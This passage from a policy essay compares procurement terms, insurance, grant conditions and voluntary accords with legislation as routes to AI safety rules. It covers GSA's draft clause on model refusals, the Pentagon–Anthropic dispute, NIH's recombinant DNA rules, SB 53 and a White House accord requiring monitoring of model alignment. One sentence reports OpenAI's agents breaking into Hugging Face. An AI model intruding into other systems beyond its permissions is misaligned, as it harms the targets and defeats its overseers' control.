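A draft GSA clause would have required vendors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies. For example, a model could have refused to help with surveillance that was against the law, but the vendor would have been in breach if the model refused only because the developer's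 usage policy forbade it. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting licence terms, including those the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

GSA planned to add the clause to new and existing schedule contracts in a routine update, after a two-week comment period. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA bypassed the usual rulemaking process, which gives the public more time to comment.

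Vendors objected to much more than the ban on refusals. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI, such as a feature in ordinary office software. It also opposed a ban on AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", since few companies can trace every part of a modern software product.

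The flow-down terms were hardest on small firms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI developer complied with the whole clause, but it buys access to the model by clicking "accept" on terms it can't negotiate.

GSA extended the deadline for comments to 3 April and took the clause out of the update. On 17 June it published a new version that covers only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and deals mainly with protecting government data. The government's licence would cover only the work in the contract, and a model could again refuse requests under its developer's policies. GSA also softened the ban on foreign AI and promised vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before it ended a contract for cause, according to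 Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This version was also a draft for comment, so vendors did not yet have to follow it.

The suppliers got GSA to change its terms, which left developers free to keep their safety limits. No one can tell how much those limits mattered to GSA, because the draft could have raised costs for so many vendors that GSA might have backed down even if no AI model had ever refused a request.

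Federal buyers set some conditions on what a model says. Under an executive order of July 2025, agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model should answer factual questions accurately and admit when it is unsure, which is close to a norm relevant to alignment. But White House guidance from December 2025 lets vendors show compliance largely with documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model. The government also wants safety tests before agencies use AI in policing or medicine. At the same time, it has tried to use its purchasing to remove safety requirements that developers set themselves.

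### Broadband money and state AI laws

The federal government has also used grants to discourage state AI regulation. In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. States planned to connect those places for much less, leaving about $20 billion unspent. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for the leftover money, as far as federal law allows.

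The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. That wording could cover laws on discrimination by AI, and perhaps some laws that require developers to publish their safety practices, such as California's. A state could therefore drop its disclosure rules to meet a condition on broadband money, even though supporters of funding conditions want buyers and insurers to spread such rules.

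In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have given states extra broadband money if they paused their AI laws. Five months later, the president tried to get much the same result without a vote.

The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt states' own purchases of AI. If Congress passed such a law, California might lose its power to regulate developers in general but keep its power to choose its suppliers. Purchasing terms like those under N-5-26 would then matter more, though they would protect only people who deal with state agencies.

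### Rules without a vote

Critics can reasonably ask why an insurer, a foundation or a procurement officer should decide how safe AI has to be. No legislature approved the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term or the broadband condition, and private payers don't answer to voters. A regulator normally has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and give reasons that a court can examine, but an insurer can rewrite its conditions at the next renewal without doing any of this.

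The usual reply is that anyone who dislikes the conditions can decline the money, which is a good answer when they would lose only the deal. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so it could have given up the agreement and lost less than 1 percent of its revenue. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. If nothing more than the deal had been at stake, the two sides would have disagreed about safety and stopped doing business.

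But by refusing, Anthropic lost its other federal customers as well as the agreement, and contractors began to reconsider using Claude. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

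A company that turns down an ordinary offer is no worse off than if nobody had made it. But Anthropic, which sold to the Pentagon and then refused its new terms, ended up worse off than a company that had never dealt with the Pentagon. The Pentagon gained its power by threatening to influence what other customers bought, even though it was not a dominant buyer of Claude. A payer's share of a company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to how freely that company can refuse.

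Some suppliers depend on one buyer. A firm that writes software only for the American military can't replace the Pentagon, and could go out of business if the Pentagon merely declined to renew its contract. For such a firm, a condition in the contract works much like a law, but without a law's safeguards. An insurer's conditions would work the same way if cover were compulsory and only one company sold it, which is roughly what a single mutual for frontier developers would create.

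The US Supreme Court has ruled on when states are free to turn down federal money. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which pays for poor people's health care and made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. The broadband money is new and much smaller than Medicaid, so a court might well find that states can refuse it. But the condition has a weakness, because the Court also expects conditions to relate to the purpose of the grant, and laws about AI have little to do with laying cable.

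Even where the recipient can refuse the terms, the other people they affect often can't. Tenants in Steubenville had no part in the grant that paid for the cameras in their hallways, and Americans whose messages an agency might search with AI would not be parties to its contract. Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have protected those Americans, but nobody elected Anthropic, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Katsas wrote, in the Pentagon's favor, that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

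That is a strong argument against letting a supplier decide which wars to support, but a weaker one against letting it decline work it thinks its product can't do safely, because the government can still buy elsewhere or make the product itself. The argument also depends on the law already limiting what officials may do with AI, which Anthropic doubted in the case of surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by passing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind the military whichever model it buys.

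Until then, buyers could at least publish drafts of their terms. GSA did so briefly, and it dropped the two terms that would have overridden developers' safety policies. Hegseth instead issued his terms as a memorandum. GSA still heard mostly from vendors and their lawyers, because few members of the public follow updates to federal purchasing schedules.

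## Are private conditions faster than legislation?

CSIS, the think tank that praised cyber insurers for their speed, dates Congress's slowness on cybersecurity from the mid-1990s. Insurers will look much quicker if they are timed only from 2019, when ransomware began to cost them a lot of money. A fairer comparison would time both from the first organised call for a practice, such as a public letter from scientists or a bill in a legislature, until the practice binds most of the people whose conduct matters. It usually takes much longer to find out whether those people follow it.

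### Recombinant DNA

The best case for speed comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments and asking the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, laboratories put off the experiments.

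About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. NIH turned this principle into detailed rules, held a public hearing on them in February 1976 and issued them that June as a condition of its grants. The rules banned six kinds of experiment and set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest. Riskier work also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee to check its own researchers' plans.

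NIH had binding rules in place for most American laboratories doing recombinant DNA work 16 months after Asilomar, or 23 months after Berg's letter. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

NIH's rules did not bind companies that took no federal money. Very few such companies existed in 1976, and Genentech, the best known, had opened only that April. Many later companies worked with university scientists, and NIH soon extended its condition to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory for everyone in the city in February 1977, and New York and Maryland passed state laws with a similar aim.

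Other companies followed NIH's rules without being legally required to. In 1979 the drug company Eli Lilly asked NIH's advisory committee for permission to grow engineered bacteria in batches above the rules' 10-litre limit, although the committee had no power to stop it. From 1980 NIH let companies register projects voluntarily and keep their trade secrets confidential. A company that ignored the rules risked losing a lawsuit if something escaped, and would have given Congress a reason to revive the bills.

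Evidence about whether laboratories followed the rules came slowly and was mixed. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results. In 1981 NIH took grants away from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of biosafety committees for the minutes of recent meetings. Many sent nothing useful, and some had not met for years. The group was a critic of the system, and a committee with poor records may still have read proposals carefully. NIH had also exempted most routine experiments by then, because the accidents scientists feared had not happened. Even so, NIH had relied on these committees for 28 years before an outside group showed that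 some barely functioned.

Recombinant DNA is weak evidence for private conditions, because NIH is a government agency funded by Congress. It also funded most of the relevant laboratories, and no foundation, insurer or customer has that much leverage over frontier AI developers.

### Conditions by the clock

For most of the other cases, the result depends heavily on where the clock starts.

| Condition | First organised call | Bound most of its targets | Time taken | Evidence that they follow it |
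|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH rules on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | June 1976 | About 2 years | Breaches from 1977, inactive committees in 2004 |
| Boiler inspection by insurers | 1866 | Unclear; first national code in 1914 | Up to 48 years or more | Inspectors found many defects, but explosions had not fallen by 1890 |
| Multi-factor login for cyber cover | 2005 | About 2021 | 16 years | Somewhat fewer incidents in a 2023 study |
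| Bangladesh Accord | 2011 | May 2013, for brands that signed | About 2 years | About 85% of initial hazards fixed by 2018 |
| Pentagon cybersecurity rules | 2011 | End of 2017 | Over 6 years | Auditors found gaps in 2019; certification applies in full from 2028 |
| AI exclusions | 2025 | Available from January 2026; share of policies unknown | Under a year to become available | None needed, since an exclusion requires no precaution |

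Cyber insurers acted quickly after their ransomware losses, making multi-factor login an ordinary requirement within about two renewals, but federal regulators had addressed data security much earlier. In October 2005, federal bank regulators told American banks that passwords alone were too weak for risky transactions. CSIS also lists federal data-security rules for health care and finance that date from 2003. The insurers' requirements came 18 years after those rules but were more specific, since the rules left companies a lot of freedom to choose their safeguards.

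There are also two plausible dates from which to measure how long the Accord took. Brands signed it about three weeks after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013. Unions and labour groups had proposed a similar binding agreement in 2011, after a fire killed 29 workers at another factory. That agreement needed four companies to take effect, but only two signed.

AI exclusions spread through state filings faster than anything else in the table. But in earlier markets, according to CSIS, insurers eventually went beyond exclusions and offered cover to customers who accepted conditions on how they managed the risk. Only a few specialist insurers offer such cover for AI. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that pace would be far too slow for a technology that changes within months.

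### AI laws by the same clock

California's Senate Bill 53 took about as long as NIH's rules. Its predecessor, SB 1047, appeared in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The replacement dropped the earlier bill's emphasis on liability. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after the first bill appeared. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

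Counting from the first bill makes California look a little faster than it was, because some AI safety groups were already calling for published safety frameworks in 2023. Even counting from September 2023, the law took 28 months. Its penalties are small, though. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it caps them at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI took in $1 million every 40 minutes in 2025.

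| Law | Clock starts | Binds its targets | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Due in January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | 4 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 8 months or more |
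| Federal AI safety bills | June 2026 for the latest round | No date | Unknown |

New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature.

The European Union's AI Act has been much slower. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The EU's AI Office could start enforcing that chapter in August 2026 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026).

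The Act's rules for high-risk systems should have started then too. The Council approved changes to the Act in late June, about five weeks before that deadline (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and another group has until August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that Brussels has only given itself more time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The delay came partly from private standards bodies, which had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply.

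Congress had several AI proposals before it in 2026, but there was no sign by early December that any had become law. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, drawn from a broader AI proposal, followed in July and would require transparency reports and audits (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In September, three senators were negotiating another safety bill.

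States kept legislating in the meantime. California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), appeared to have failed in July 2026, but Newsom signed it in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The state has until January 2028 to designate the IVOs that will assess new frontier models. A companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029.

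By this measure, the fastest AI laws match the fastest funding conditions, and the slowest laws take several times as long. SB 53 probably moved quickly because leading developers were already doing most of what it required. It also applied to only a handful of companies, most of them based in California. A payer that wants to influence frontier developers also benefits from there being so few of them.

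### The White House accord

In 2026 the White House tried a third route, which needed neither a law nor a payment. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an external auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

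On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

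The accord's published terms do not make any money depend on compliance. A company that missed a deadline would not lose a federal contract, a grant or an insurance policy, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there are no other penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its first deadline comes only three months after the signing, but the accord is a set of promises, which can be quick because the companies choose what to promise and face no penalty for breaking their word.

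Companies keep some of their voluntary safety commitments. Several developers made such commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies had followed through, and gave them an average score of about 50%. Some companies may have done more without disclosing it.

The government could easily turn the accord into a condition. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, could require an audit report from a developer before any other agency buys that developer's models. An insurer could ask for the same report before renewing the developer's policy. In either case, someone would need to read the report and be willing to turn the developer away.

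### Adoption and effect

A rule that spreads quickly may take years to prevent any harm, and a slower rule may prevent more. Suppose an industry has 100 serious incidents a year. An insurers' condition takes effect after one year, reaches 80 percent of companies and prevents a tenth of their incidents, or about eight a year. A law takes effect after four years, but it gives inspectors access and prevents 40 incidents a year. By the end of the fifth year, the condition would have prevented 32 incidents and the law 40.

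The condition would still be worth having in the meantime, especially if the worst accident were likely to come in the second year. But supporters who measure only how soon a condition appears in contracts would rank it far ahead of the law, even though the law would overtake it within a year of taking effect.

Multi-factor login resembles the insurers' condition in this example, because insurers spread it quickly but it seems to have reduced incidents only modestly. The Accord also spread quickly. Its effect was large but took longer, because factories needed five years to make most of the repairs. A law requiring the same repairs would have faced the same shortage of money and engineers.

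Laws can also fail to prevent what they were meant to prevent, even months after taking effect. SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The law mostly requires developers to publish and report, so it may help other companies avoid a similar failure more than it could have helped OpenAI avoid this one.

### Preparing the way for law, or replacing it

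Private rules can make legislation easier by settling the technical details first. CSIS writes that state and local governments almost always adopt the fire codes that grew out of insurers' work, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them in SB 53, so legislators could see that the requirement was practical.

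Cybersecurity shows how relying on private rules can delay legislation. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the United States could have required companies to report cyber incidents 20 years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that the private sector, led by insurers, would collect the data. Insurers never did so systematically, and Congress didn't pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. By then, two decades of evidence about attacks and defences had gone unrecorded.

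CSIS draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same years, that insurers had to act because Congress could not. Both accounts are probably partly right. Business groups fought cybersecurity legislation for their own reasons and helped defeat a major Senate bill in 2012, so faith in insurers was not the only obstacle. But opponents could also cite insurers' work as a reason not to legislate.

NIH's rules on recombinant DNA both helped and hindered legislation. Cambridge and two states copied them into law, while scientists who opposed the bills in Congress argued that the rules were working and a statute would be too rigid. The lack of a federal law probably did little harm because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, but nobody can count on that happening with AI.

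The White House accord could lead to legislation or take its place. Its text says that lawmakers may eventually want to codify the measures. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

At least two of the signatories want federal legislation as well as the accord. In September, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's draft bill would make developers test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. It would also let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. These companies are not using the accord to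 argue that no law is needed, though a developer may have commercial reasons to want a federal law, especially one that replaces stricter state laws.

The outcome may depend on what the auditors publish. Cyber insurers kept most of their claims data private, so lawmakers could not see how little the industry knew. If the accord's auditors report only to company boards, Congress will be in the same position. The administration has already been secretive about a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. LaCasse reports that the administration shared an outline with a few companies in August 2026, and that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right then asked it to make the details public.

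### The cases people remember

Historians and campaigners write about NIH's rules and the Bangladesh Accord because they succeeded. Few people remember the 2011 agreement that only two companies signed, although it had the same aim as the Accord. Unlike a failed bill, a safety requirement that an insurer considers and drops usually leaves no public record.

Studying only successful attempts can badly distort a comparison of speed. Suppose campaigners try to get 100 safety practices into private contracts and another 100 into law. Ten of the private attempts succeed, each in two years, and 30 of the laws pass, each in four. Private conditions would look twice as fast, but after four years three times as many practices would be in force through legislation. Nobody knows the real success rates for AI or for most other technologies.

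Disasters also distort the comparison, because they speed up both private conditions and legislation. Congress passed its terrorism insurance law 14 months after the September 11 attacks. Bangladesh's parliament amended the labour law in July 2013, less than three months after the Rana Plaza collapse and two months after brands signed the Accord.
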